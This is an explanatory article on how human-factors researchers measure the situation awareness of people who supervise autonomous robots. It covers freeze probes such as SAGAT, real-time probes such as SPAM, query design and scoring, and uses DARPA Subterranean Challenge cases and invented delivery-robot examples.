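# Measuring the Situation Awareness of People Who Supervise Autonomous Robots: Freeze Probes, Real-Time Probes and Their Problems

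## What a robot supervisor must know, and how that can be tested

Situation awareness is a person's perception of what is happening in a task, understanding of what it means, and expectation of what comes next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, developed tests of it for fighter pilots in the 1980s and later applied them to air traffic control, power plants and robotics. In robotics, the person tested is often a supervisor, who monitors robots that act on their own and steps in when needed. Researchers ask the supervisor about the current state of the task, either while the task is paused and the displays are hidden or while the task keeps running. They then compare the answers with a record of what was true.

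The Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, illustrates how much one supervisor may have to follow. In the final, in September 2021, each team had 60 minutes to search an unfamiliar underground course in Kentucky for 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors. A report earned a point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. Only one member of each team could direct the robots once they had gone in. The organisers meant this rule to limit human intervention and force teams to build highly autonomous robots, according to *CERBERUS* (2022), a paper on one team's earlier rounds.

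Team MARBLE came third, with 18 points, using two legged robots and two wheeled ones. Its paper, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), records what the supervisor did minute by minute. Apart from launching the robots, the supervisor took manual control five times, for 18 minutes in all. More than half of that went on a single problem: one of the legged robots had reached dense fog in a tunnel, and its software could not plan a path through. The supervisor drove it through by hand, watching compressed, low-resolution video, and then let it go back to exploring by itself. It went on to report six more objects. (The paper's table of interventions credits the fog with two points and an earlier detour through a cave corridor with six, but the running text twice gives six for the fog.)

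To do this, the supervisor had to notice that the robot was making no progress, understand that fog was the cause, and foresee that the ground beyond it was worth searching. The supervisor also had to judge that three other robots could be left alone for ten minutes. That kind of judgement does not always turn out well. Later in the run, the supervisor began steering a legged robot towards a staircase, and 22 seconds later the other legged robot slipped on a rock and fell. A wheeled robot had broken down three minutes before that fall. In between, the supervisor had incoming reports to check and video to watch, and spotted five objects in the video that the robots' own detectors had missed. Those five objects made up more than a quarter of the team's score.

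MARBLE sent in only four robots so that one person could keep track of them all. Other teams also found that a supervisor could keep track of only so much. *NeBula* (2021), by Team CoSTAR, describes supervisors who were so overwhelmed with remembering tasks that they had little attention left for what the robots were doing and how the mission was progressing. The team built a software assistant to remember the tasks for them.

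### Three levels of awareness

Most researchers use Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, first published in the late 1980s. In Endsley's 1994 restatement, in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, a person with situation awareness perceives the relevant "elements" of the surroundings within some stretch of time and space, understands what they mean, and can project their state in the near future. Endsley calls these level 1, level 2 and level 3, and each builds on the one before.

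An incident in one of the competition's practice runs illustrates all three. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how a legged robot was exploring the part of the course that imitated a city's underground structures when it came to a long flight of stairs leading down. The laser scanner on the robot's back had a limited field of view and never detected the bottom of the stairs, so the planning software produced no route down.

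- Level 1, perception: the supervisor sees that the robot is at the top of the stairs and has stopped advancing.
- Level 2, comprehension: the supervisor works out that the scanner cannot pick up the lower steps, and that the robot has neither broken down nor finished its search.
- Level 3, projection: the supervisor expects the robot to get no further by this route without help, and expects a target point at the foot of the stairs to bring it into the next section.

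The team's supervisor did set such a point, once it had become clear that the robot could not go on.

People can fail at any of these levels. The most common problem at level 1 is that attention narrows to one thing. Endsley gives the example of an airliner that crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972, killing 99 people, because everyone in the cockpit was busy with a landing-gear indicator and nobody noticed the aircraft descending. A supervisor who spends ten minutes driving one robot through fog runs a milder version of the same risk. At level 2, a person may have all the facts but explain them wrongly. The person will find this mistake hard to correct, because they interpret each new fact in light of it. For example, a supervisor who wrongly believes that the robot at the stairs has finished its search will see nothing odd in its standing still. At level 3, a person who understands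 the present well may still be poor at predicting what will happen next.

The definition does not specify which "elements" matter, and Endsley argues that no list could serve both a pilot and a factory operator. For people who direct search robots, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) lists the robots' status and errors, their choice of route, the division of work among them, the communication links, the terrain and the time remaining. Nobody can hold all of that in mind for four robots at once, so a researcher has to establish what a supervisor needs to know before asking about it. Some theorists describe awareness as a continuous process of keeping up with events rather than a stock of knowledge, but Salmon, Stanton and colleagues point out in *Situation Awareness Measurement* that most existing measures are based on Endsley's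 model.

### Supervisors, operators, teammates and bystanders

What a person needs to know about a robot also depends on their role. *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (Scholtz, 2003) distinguishes several roles and sets out the information each one needs. The supervisor oversees the whole situation and judges whether the robots' actions serve the mission. An operator adjusts one robot's control settings, replaces an unsuitable behaviour or drives the robot remotely. A mechanic makes physical repairs, such as fixing a camera. A teammate works with the robot much as with a human colleague and gives it commands that don't change the overall plan. A bystander shares the robot's surroundings but has no shared task with it, like a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot on the pavement and wants to know which way it will turn.

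The same person can move between roles within minutes. MARBLE's supervisor became an operator when a robot entered the fog and a supervisor again when it left. While driving, the supervisor needed to know about the few metres of tunnel in front of that robot. Before and after, the supervisor needed to know which of the four robots most needed help. Asking for the distance to the nearest wall would be a fair test in the fog but nearly pointless 15 minutes later, when a good supervisor would have no reason to know it.

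*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five activities that make up supervision, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. With capable robots, monitoring can take up most of the time, and people are not very good at it.

### Out of the loop

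People keep track of a task partly by doing it. A driver, for example, is more likely than a passenger to know the last few turns, because the driver made them. Endsley argued that when automation stops operators from working actively with information, they are less likely to stay aware of it, and so do worse at both monitoring the system and taking over from it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Automation can therefore make awareness harder to maintain while also increasing the need for it.

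Supervisors miss changes and errors for several reasons. Watching for rare events is tedious, and attention drifts. The more reliable an automated aid has been, the more people trust it and the less they check it, so they are worst placed to catch its errors when those errors have become rare. And an automated system can change what it is doing without any action by the supervisor, who then has no action of their own to remember. Chen and colleagues cite a finding from aviation that pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected mode changes in an automated system. They also describe an experiment in which participants monitored video from an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle, and had to report whenever a target they had already found moved on the map. Participants missed most of these changes, especially when the ground vehicle stopped at the same moment and its status bar flashed.

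Automation can raise a supervisor's awareness as well as lower it. In a study by Ruff and others, reviewed by Chen and colleagues, participants controlled one, two or four unmanned aircraft. They were most aware when the automation proposed actions and waited for their consent, less aware when they did everything by hand, and least aware when the automation went ahead unless they overruled it. Adding aircraft lowered awareness in every condition, but most under manual control. Having something to do seems to help until the work leaves no attention for the wider situation.

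A later study of four unmanned aircraft, by Cummings and Mitchell, found a different effect on awareness from automation that acts unless overruled. With this automation, participants had their best scores for perception and comprehension but no such advantage in projection, and they destroyed more targets by mistake than they did with less automation. This result is a good reason to measure the three levels separately, since an average could have made the riskiest condition look like the safest.

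### Why results are a poor guide to awareness

Mission results are a poor substitute for questioning the supervisors of autonomous robots, because the robots may succeed whether or not anyone is paying attention. Robinson and colleagues ran 16 search missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge, about ten hours in total, some with a human operator and some with the robots on their own. Overall, the teams with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety incidents. In routine conditions, though, teams with and without an operator had comparable scores for objects, distance and coverage. An inattentive operator might therefore have scored about as well on a routine mission as an attentive one.

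Suppose, for example, that robots complete nine missions in ten without help, and that an attentive supervisor rescues every mission that would otherwise fail. Over 20 missions, the attentive supervisor would have 20 successes and an inattentive one about 18. Chance could easily produce a gap of two, so an experimenter who looked only at successes would probably miss a very large difference in awareness.

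Bad results can also be misleading about what a supervisor knew. MARBLE's attempt to drive a robot down the stairs failed because the radio link kept cutting out, so the failure is not evidence that the supervisor misread the situation. People can also know what they need to know and still choose badly. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, participants knew that an automated aid was better than they were at detecting targets, but 84% of them still tended not to use it. Salmon and colleagues similarly argue that a novice may be well aware of the situation but perform poorly for lack of experience, while an expert can perform adequately with an incomplete or inaccurate understanding of it.

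A person can also make a reasonable choice based on a false picture of the situation. Endsley interprets the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner this way. The crew mistook the aircraft for an attacker, and their decision to warn it off and then fire followed from that mistake. The distinction matters for prevention because a false picture calls for better displays or information, while a bad choice calls for training or different rules. Endsley concludes that good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. In one of Endsley's studies, awareness was associated with performance only among participants who had the skill to use it, and some who knew they had lost track of the situation avoided trouble by acting more cautiously.

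### Ways of measuring awareness

We can infer little about a supervisor's situation awareness from results, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence. Salmon and colleagues found over thirty techniques for measuring it and reviewed seventeen. Apart from performance measures, most belong to five families.

In a freeze probe, the experimenter stops a simulation, blanks the displays so that the supervisor cannot look up the answers, and asks questions such as where each robot is and which will need help next. Each question is called a query, and one round of questions is a probe. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the late 1980s for simulated air combat. Engineers at the aircraft maker Northrop used it to compare cockpit designs.

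During a real-time probe, the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The main example is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues introduced in 1998 for air traffic controllers. An experimenter telephones the controller and asks a question, such as which of two aircraft is higher. Experimenters use the speed of a correct answer as the main evidence of awareness.

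Self-ratings are easier to collect, because people score their own awareness on a scale, usually after the task. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor developed at the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine, they rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available, and their understanding. The weakness of self-ratings is that people can't take into account what they never noticed. Endsley suspects that the ratings mostly measure confidence, and they also tend to be higher when the task went well.

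In observer ratings, an expert watches the supervisor at work and rates their situation awareness. This disturbs the task very little and suits field exercises that cannot be paused. However, the expert can judge only from what the supervisor says and does, and a quiet supervisor may know far more than they show.

An eye tracker shows where a person looked and for how long, and electrical recordings from the scalp can indicate whether the brain registered an event. But a supervisor may look at a stalled robot for several seconds without noticing that it has stalled, and neither instrument can measure how the supervisor interpreted what they saw.

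## Running a freeze probe, from task analysis to score

Most of the work in SAGAT comes before the first participant arrives. A researcher has to find out what the supervisor needs to know, write queries whose answers can be checked against a log, and plan the freezes. Endsley gave practical advice on each step in a chapter of the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Until then, the method had been used mostly in fighter simulators, so robot researchers have to adapt some of it.

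A later study comes closer to robot supervision. In *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000) tested ten experienced controllers in a simulation where pilots chose their own routes and kept their own distance from other aircraft. The controllers mostly watched, and stepped in when two aircraft failed to stay apart. In half of the runs, the researchers gave them an extra window listing the height, heading or speed that each manoeuvring aircraft was aiming for, to see whether it helped.

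### From goals to information needs

A goal-directed task analysis starts with the main goals of a job. The analyst breaks each goal into subgoals, identifies the decisions each subgoal requires, and then lists the information needed for each decision at all three levels of awareness.

*Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) presents such an analysis for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. One branch starts with flight safety, moves down to avoiding conflicts and then to separating aircraft, and ends with the question of whether two aircraft have enough vertical distance between them. To answer it, a controller needs to know each aircraft's altitude and rate of climb (level 1), the vertical distance between them now (level 2) and what that distance will be further along their routes (level 3).

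Endsley and Rodgers based the analysis on about 24 hours of interviews with eight controllers who were working as instructors. Each controller watched replays of one or two real incidents to jog their memory, gave a 90-minute interview, and came back for another 90 minutes to correct the result. Experts tend to summarise and over-generalise when they describe their own thinking, so Endsley and Rodgers also checked the analysis against seven videotaped simulations. They then sent the full draft to all eight controllers for review. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) warn military testers to allow time for this work. They think it is worthwhile when a new system is likely to affect awareness, and note that an analysis already exists for some roles.

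Endsley and Rodgers asked what controllers would ideally like to know, whether or not any display provided it. In a study that compares displays, a list based on what the old display shows would favour that display. They left out rules and procedures, which don't change during a shift. They also removed some things the instructors had mentioned, such as the number of airports (too static) and the controller's own fatigue (not part of the outside situation). They did not rank the goals, since priorities change from minute to minute.

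Suppose a company employs one person to supervise three delivery robots, A, B and C. The main goal is to deliver parcels on time without hurting anyone, and one subgoal is to keep every robot moving. The supervisor must repeatedly decide which robot, if any, needs help first. To do that, the supervisor needs to know each robot's position, speed and battery charge (level 1), understand why a stationary robot has stopped (level 2), and foresee which robot will run late or run low on charge if left alone (level 3).

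### Writing queries that have an answer

A need on the list can become a query only if someone can establish the right answer afterwards. Endsley had this problem in an early experiment with fighter pilots, described in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce. Of the 26 queries, 11 needed data that the simulator had not stored and another five could only be judged subjectively, so Endsley analysed the remaining ten. It is better to check what the simulator's log file records before writing the queries.

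SAGAT queries usually ask people to pick from a list or mark a point on a scale. The fighter pilots, for example, marked an aircraft's altitude on a vertical scale in thousands of feet. Endsley's reason is that people remember more when the question gives them a cue.

In some jobs, trends matter more than exact numbers. A plant operator, for example, acts on a rising level more than on its exact value. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, whose chapter is also in the Garland and Endsley volume, adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms as the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), which uses queries about trends. An operator says whether the level in a tank has risen, fallen or stayed the same compared with the recent past, how it compares with normal, and how it will develop over the next few minutes. The inventory has 105 queries, one for each of 35 plant measurements in each of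 three time frames. Similarly, for a delivery robot, "Is Robot B falling behind schedule?" may be a fairer query than its speed to one decimal place.

The order of queries can also reveal answers. In the air traffic study, every freeze began with a map that showed only the boundaries of the controller's area and its navigation points. The controller marked where the aircraft were. The computer then asked about altitude, heading and so on, in random order, only for aircraft the controller had placed, so the queries did not remind controllers of aircraft they had forgotten. A researcher who uses this method has to decide how to score queries about a robot that the supervisor left off the map, because leaving them out would reward supervisors for forgetting robots.

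### All the queries or a random subset

Few studies have time to ask every query at every freeze. Endsley recommends drawing a random selection from a fixed set each time. Collier and Follesø had a computer pick 12 of their 105 queries at each freeze, spread evenly over the parts of the plant and the three time frames.

The queries should cover more than whatever the study is meant to improve. If a study of a display that shows battery charge more clearly asks only about batteries, participants notice and start watching the batteries at the expense of something else, and this shift of attention looks like a gain in awareness. Endsley allows researchers to include certain queries at every stop, provided that they also ask a random sample from the whole range. They can also drop queries that make no sense in the scenario, such as queries about breakdowns in a simulation that has none.

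Asking only about the most urgent matter has a similar drawback, because it shows participants where to look when the task resumes. A probe that avoids this will include some queries that seem irrelevant to participants at the time. Endsley advises having them answer these queries anyway, partly because they may be unaware of the fact that makes a query important.

Sources disagree about whether a supervisor should know a little about everything. Endsley and Rodgers argue that information may become secondary but never irrelevant, since a controller needs some awareness of it to know that it can wait. They cite a near-collision between two airliners in which the controller knew of the possible conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks and stopped monitoring it. One of the pilots swerved in time, but 24 people were injured. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, an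 entry on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, argues against treating all aircraft as equal. It cites an experiment in which controllers recalled twice as much about aircraft they had been controlling heavily as about the rest. It also cites a suggestion by Gronlund and others that remembering details of the rest may even be a sign of poorer awareness.

Both sides have a point, and the wording of the queries can accommodate them. A good supervisor should know that Robot B is still on its route and needs nothing, but has no reason to know that it is 140 metres from its next turn.

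### Practice and instructions

Participants need to practise answering, or the first few freezes will measure how well they handle the answer screen. Endsley finds that three to five practice freezes are usually enough. The fighter pilots got far more, with three sessions of instruction and 18 practice runs.

Endsley recommends that participants do the main task as they normally would and treat the queries as secondary. They should guess when unsure, with no penalty for a wrong guess. Guessing is reasonable here because people at work also fill gaps in their knowledge with what experience leads them to expect, and act on it. Participants may skip a query if they can't even guess, but a skipped query is scored as wrong, the same as a wrong guess.

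### When to stop, how often and for how long

Freezes should come at random times. If they always follow a breakdown, or always come at the same minute, participants learn to expect them and prepare, as Endsley had seen in earlier studies. A freeze tied to an event can also raise awareness artificially, because a supervisor who has learned that the screen goes blank soon after a robot fails will know from the freeze that some robot has failed.

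Random freezes often miss the interesting moments. Suppose a run with the delivery robots lasts 20 minutes and freezes can fall anywhere in the last 15. If a robot gets into trouble for one minute in that period, a single random freeze has a 1 in 15 chance of catching it, and three well-spaced freezes have about a 1 in 5 chance. Endsley accepts this drawback in exchange for a fair sample of the whole job, and suggests sorting the answers later by what was happening at each freeze.

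Researchers who need answers about a particular event, such as a robot breakdown, can draw the freeze times at random and then stage the event half a minute before some of them. They also need some breakdowns with no freeze afterwards, and some freezes with no breakdown beforehand, so that participants can't use one to predict the other.

Endsley's informal rule is to allow three to five minutes before the first stop, so that people can build a picture of the situation, and at least a minute between stops. For the delivery robots, a researcher could pick three random times between minute 5 and minute 19, and redraw all three if any two are less than a minute apart. One draw might give 7:40, 9:05 and 16:20. It is sensible to use each schedule equally often with each display under test, so that neither display gets the easier moments.

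Endsley knows of no upper limit on the number of stops in a run. Three stops in 15 minutes caused no measurable harm to fighter pilots' performance, and Collier and Follesø froze one of their long scenarios 13 times. The total number of answers matters more. In Endsley's experience, 30 to 60 answers per query for each design have been adequate when the same people try every design. Twelve supervisors who each do one run per display, with three freezes, would give 12 × 3 = 36 answers per query if every freeze included every query. If each freeze used a random half of the queries, the number would fall to about 18, and each supervisor would need a second run to reach the range. In the air traffic study, ten controllers did three runs per display with four freezes per run, which gave 120 freezes for each display, well above this range.

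Endsley generally recommends ending each freeze after a set time, however many queries the participant has answered. Freezes of two minutes caused no difficulty, and in one experiment pilots' answers were no less accurate five minutes into a freeze than at its beginning. In the air traffic study, controllers instead finished every query, which took about five minutes. With four freezes, a controller spent about 20 minutes answering queries in a run of roughly 45 minutes of simulated traffic. A fixed limit keeps the interruption the same length for everybody, but slow readers answer fewer queries. Endsley counts a query as wrong if the participant saw it and did not answer, and leaves queries that never appeared out of the score, so the software has to record which queries it displayed.

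Random timing can also interrupt people at bad moments. The air traffic freezes came on schedule even if a controller was busy, and the controllers rated the method as moderately intrusive. Endsley and colleagues suggested avoiding such moments. A short delay, say until the supervisor has finished speaking, probably does little harm, but delaying freezes until nothing is happening would sample only the quiet parts of the job.

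### Freezing, asking and resuming

The computer saves the state of everything as the displays go blank. The researcher also has to make sure the operator can't get answers from handwritten notes, a second monitor, a phone that shows alerts from the robots, a colleague, or any other source. In the nuclear control room, Collier and Follesø had the operators face away from the displays.

If several people work in the same simulation, Endsley recommends that they all stop, answer without talking, and resume together. Researchers can then compare their answers. Bolstad and Cuevas (2010), in *Integrating Situation Awareness Assessment Into Test and Evaluation*, list the possible outcomes for two team members: both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong, in the same way or in different ways. If two supervisors both believe that Robot C is waiting at a crossing when a van is blocking it,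 the display may be misleading them. If only one believes it, the other had the right answer and did not pass it on.

The air traffic researchers gave controllers a few seconds to look at the restored radar screen before the simulation restarted. Researchers who don't need to measure performance after the freeze can end the run there and start a new one. Those who do measure performance have to consider whether the freezes change it. Endsley's precaution is to run half of the trials without freezes.

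### When the robots are real

In a simulator, one command stops the whole world. With physical robots, the researcher has to stop or hide each part of it separately.

During a freeze, a wheeled robot can brake where it is, but a walking robot must be able to stand still safely and a small drone may have to land. Braking also takes time. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that slows evenly to a halt over two seconds travels another 1.5 metres. The correct answers should therefore be based on where the robots were when the screen went blank, not where they stopped. If a route planner or a timeout keeps running during the pause, a robot may also give up on its task or choose a new route before the supervisor can see it again.

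The surroundings have to stop as well. In a laboratory, actors can hold their positions and assistants can leave doors and boxes alone. On a public pavement, the van that blocked Robot C may drive off during the questions, leaving the supervisor with a different problem when the run resumes. In that case it is better to end the run at the freeze, because the researcher then needs only a record of that moment and doesn't have to keep the surroundings unchanged.

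A supervisor can learn a lot about the robots during a freeze by hearing a motor strain, a wheel spin, an alarm or an assistant talking to a robot's safety driver. Stopping the robots removes some of these sounds, and headphones can mask more. Blanking the screen does not help if the supervisor can still see the robots through a window, in a reflection or over the top of the monitor. Moving the supervisor to another room for the whole experiment solves most of these problems, but the test is fair only if supervisors of such robots normally work out of sight of them.

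Endsley wrote the advice for simulators and was cautious about using it elsewhere. She suggested questioning a pilot in flight while a second pilot takes the controls, but only with extreme caution, and perhaps not at all in some fields. A second supervisor could likewise take over the delivery robots. This is safe, but the task continues during the questions, so the first supervisor returns to a changed situation and needs a proper handover. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) also describes freezes as hard to carry out in real-world activities, especially with several people in several places.

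Researchers can also freeze a recording, which avoids having to stop anything physical. Endsley describes researchers who filmed events in a nuclear control room and later showed the tapes to other people, pausing for queries. Every participant saw the same events, but Endsley notes that nobody knew how closely the awareness of people who only watch resembles that of people doing the task. This matters less for supervisors who spend most of their time watching, though a recording still cannot respond when they step in.

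### Marking the answers

For level 1 queries, the ground truth usually comes from the log. For higher-level queries, a person often has to judge the correct answer, and Endsley's standard is the judgement of an experienced observer with access to all the information. In the air traffic study, an expert filled in a form at each freeze with the radar data and flight details in view, while the controller answered from memory.

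Queries about the future need particular care because supervisors can act on their predictions and change the outcome. Letting the task continue and checking what happens can work for a plant measurement over the next few minutes. But if a supervisor foresees that Robot A will run low on charge and sends it home early, the log will have no record of low charge, and a correct prediction will look wrong. The controllers were asked which aircraft would come too close if the aircraft stayed on their current courses, which avoided this problem. In a simulator, the researcher can find the answer to such a query by copying the saved state and running the copy forward with nobody intervening.

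A physical robot's estimate of its own position may be wrong. If the map shows Robot B ten metres from its true position, a supervisor who reads the map perfectly will still give a wrong answer. In the Garland and Endsley volume, Charles Billings draws on Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which matches reality; attainable awareness, which is the best anyone could do with the information available; and the awareness a person actually has. A researcher who records both the robot's true position and its position on the screen can tell whether the supervisor missed what the screen showed or the screen was wrong. In the first case the supervisor may need training or a clearer display, and in the second the supervisor needs better information.

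Few people will get a number exactly right, so each numerical query needs a tolerance band, a margin within which an answer counts as correct. Endsley's example is a ground speed within 10 miles per hour of the true one. The five-metre rule in the Subterranean Challenge did the same for object positions. Some researchers have instead scored the size of each error, but Endsley finds right-or-wrong marking less troublesome. But it gives an answer just outside the band the same score as a wild guess, so the raw answers are worth keeping.

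The SKYbrary entry favours Richard Mogford's proposal for setting the width of the band, which is to give the queries to skilled operators first, assume that they know enough to do the job, and set the limits from their answers. This avoids requiring precision that no competent person has. But the limits would also allow for any weakness that all the experts share, so it makes sense to check the band against the decision that depends on the answer. A wider band also makes a lucky guess more likely. On a scale from 0 to 100, a blind guess succeeds about one time in ten with a band of 5 points either side, and about one time in two with a band of 25 points either side.

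Here is how one supervisor of the delivery robots might have answered at the 7:40 freeze. The company wants every robot back at the depot with at least 10% charge.

| Level | Query | Ground truth | Tolerance | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is Robot A's battery charge now? | 34% | 5 points either side | 38% | 1 |
| 2 | Why is Robot C standing still? (four choices) | A van is blocking its path | Exact choice | Waiting at a crossing | 0 |
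| 3 | If nobody steps in, what charge will Robot A have when it reaches the depot? | 4% | 5 points either side | 13% | 0 |

The supervisor had read Robot A's battery well enough but had not allowed for the hill on the way back. With a tolerance of 10 points, the last answer would have counted as correct, even though someone who expects 13% will leave the robot alone and someone who expects 4% will intervene. A tolerance of 5 points accepts only answers below the company's limit, all of which lead to the right decision.

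Collier and Follesø instead sort answers into four categories. Reporting a measurement that has drifted is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. If the measurement has not drifted, reporting drift is a false alarm, and not reporting it is a correct rejection. Separating these categories reveals when an operator reports drift everywhere. That operator would have no misses and would look alert if only reported drifts were counted.

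### Why the levels need separate scores

Suppose all 12 supervisors use both a plain map display and one that also forecasts each robot's arrival time and remaining charge. Each query gets 36 answers per display.

| Correct answers | Plain map | Map with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 30 of 36 (83%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Level 2 | 22 of 36 (61%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Level 3 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 24 of 36 (67%) |
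| Total | 66 of 108 (61%) | 66 of 108 (61%) |

The forecasts made no difference to the total scores. The separate scores suggest that the forecasts helped supervisors look ahead but drew their attention away from the robots' present state. A designer could try to fix the second effect.

Real displays have produced such trade-offs even within one level of situation awareness. Endsley found that a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of other aircraft's altitude but reduced their awareness of distance and direction. A single score for the level would have obscured that result, so it is best to score each query separately and combine scores only when there is a reason to.

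Random subsets make totals even less reliable. A supervisor might answer 90% of level 1 queries and 40% of level 3 queries correctly. If a freeze includes four level 1 queries and two level 3 queries, the expected total is 73%. If it includes two level 1 queries and four level 3 queries, the expected total is 57%, though the supervisor knows just as much. Drawing a set number of queries from each level, much as Collier and Follesø did with their time frames, removes this source of variation.

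In the air traffic study, the extra window greatly improved controllers' knowledge of which aircraft were following the advice they had been given, and this benefit appeared in one query. The researchers also calculated a combined score so that they could compare their results with an earlier study. The combined score was not related to any of their performance measures, while individual queries were related to most of the objective ones. They concluded that there was little evidence to support adding the queries together.

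## Asking questions while the robots keep running

During a freeze, supervisors have to answer from memory, but at work they can look up a robot's battery charge on the displays whenever it matters. SPAM tests them under these normal conditions, and its main measure is how quickly they answer correctly.

### From the telephone to the touch screen

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, used SPAM with 12 air traffic control instructors, who each handled simulated traffic for 30 minutes. The instructors knew that all calls would come in on one telephone line and that some callers would ask about the traffic. When a query was due, the experimenter activated the line and waited for the instructor to pick up. They then read the query from a screen, started a timer, and stopped it when the instructor answered the query.

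Each controller got six queries, each with two possible answers. Three were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. On average, controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and another 4 seconds to answer the query.

Researchers who use SPAM usually treat the time a person takes to pick up the phone as a measure of workload, because a busy person lets it ring longer. They treat the time taken to answer the question as a measure of awareness, provided that the answer is correct. Because the two steps are timed separately, a controller who finishes an instruction to a pilot before picking up doesn't get a lower awareness score for the delay.

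Computers have since replaced the telephone in some studies. Miles, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Situation Awareness Probe Questions for Predicting Air-Traffic-Management Performance*, analysed data from 71 students on a radar course. Every three minutes, a touch screen beside each student's workstation showed a prompt asking whether they were ready for a question. The students were told to accept only when their work allowed it. If they did not accept within a minute, the prompt disappeared and came back two minutes later. After accepting, they touched one of the answers on the screen.

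In a run with the three delivery robots from the previous section, a prompt might appear at 7 minutes and 40 seconds. The supervisor accepts it at 7:49, and the screen shows "Which robot will reach its next customer first?" At 7:53 the supervisor touches "Robot B". If the answer is correct, the researcher records 9 seconds to accept and 4 seconds to answer. If it is wrong, the researcher records an error and leaves the 4 seconds out of the average.

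The robots keep moving, so the correct answer can change between the prompt and the reply. Miles and colleagues marked each answer against a recording of the traffic at the time of the query. Two researchers did this independently, and a third settled any disagreements. Avoiding near-ties also helps. If a supervisor is asked which robot will reach its next customer first, and Robots A and B are both about a minute away, a pedestrian could delay one of them and change the correct answer.

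### Why speed might reveal awareness

A supervisor does not need to memorise everything on the screen. Durso and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's call sign, the name a controller uses to address it by radio. Controllers need not remember the call sign, but they must know where to find it when they need to speak to the pilot. Durso and colleagues note that controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at answering freeze queries about information they can normally see.

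Suppose three people get the query about which robot will arrive first. The first has been following the deliveries and answers at once. The second doesn't remember the arrival times but knows which corner of the screen shows them, and answers after a glance. The third has lost track, and has to find all three robots on the map and work out how far each has left to go. All three people will probably answer correctly if they can see the displays, but they will take different amounts of time. If the displays were hidden, the second person might do no better than the third.

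Durso and others first tried timing answers in a pilot study of chess players, which appears in the Garland and Endsley volume. An expert, an intermediate player and a novice watched games that a computer played against itself, and used a joystick to signal when they expected a capture. During one game they heard 18 queries while the board stayed in view. The queries were about where pieces were, what they were attacking and what a player could do next. All three players were highly accurate, but the expert answered fastest and the novice slowest.

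The study used speed for two reasons. Researchers can learn from the timing of correct answers, whereas an accuracy score is informative only when people make mistakes. Air traffic controllers were also likely to distrust any test that took them away from their radar, while a telephone call would fit into their normal work. The result is only suggestive because there was one player at each level, and an expert who happened to answer all kinds of questions quickly would have produced the same pattern.

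Here is an invented example with the delivery robots. Ines and Tom supervise the same simulated run and answer the same six queries.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Times for correct answers | 3, 4, 3, 5 and 5 seconds | 7, 9, 6, 8 and 10 seconds |
| Average time | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |

Ines and Tom are equally aware if judged by accuracy. But Tom takes 4 seconds longer to answer, which suggests that he has to work out the answers, while Ines already knows them or knows where to find them. The difference could matter in practice, because a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 6 metres in those 4 seconds.

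### What else affects the speed of an answer

Tom may read slowly, or hesitate before touching a screen. A researcher can check by adding a few queries that require no awareness of the robots, such as which of two numbers is larger. If Ines takes 2 seconds to answer these and Tom takes 5, then 3 seconds of their 4-second gap on the robot queries probably have nothing to do with the robots. The problem is smaller in a study where every supervisor uses both of the displays under test, because a slow reader will be slow with both.

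Researchers who use spoken queries also have to decide when to start the timer. At an ordinary speaking pace, a ten-word question lasts about 4 seconds, which is as long as Durso's controllers took to answer. Starting the timer at the first word in one condition and at the last word in another could therefore produce a large difference in measured response times even if people answered equally quickly in both.

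Some facts also take longer to find than others. Miles and colleagues sorted their queries into three groups, and correct answers took an average of 9, 12 and 14 seconds. Queries in the slowest group were about distances between aircraft or between an aircraft and a point on its route, which students probably had to look up on the radar display. Those in the fastest group were about things like aircraft entering the area, and required no comparison or judgement of distance. A supervisor who happens to get more distance queries will therefore look less aware than one who gets fewer.

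Display layout is harder to deal with when the study compares displays. If a new display lists the robots in order of battery charge, anyone can tell within a couple of seconds which robot has the least. To find out how much of the speed comes from the layout, a researcher could put the same query to people who first see the display when the query appears. If they answer almost as fast as supervisors who have been watching for 20 minutes, the query mainly measures how easy the display is to read. That result is useful to a designer, but it means the supervisors' fast answers are weak evidence that they were keeping track of the robots.

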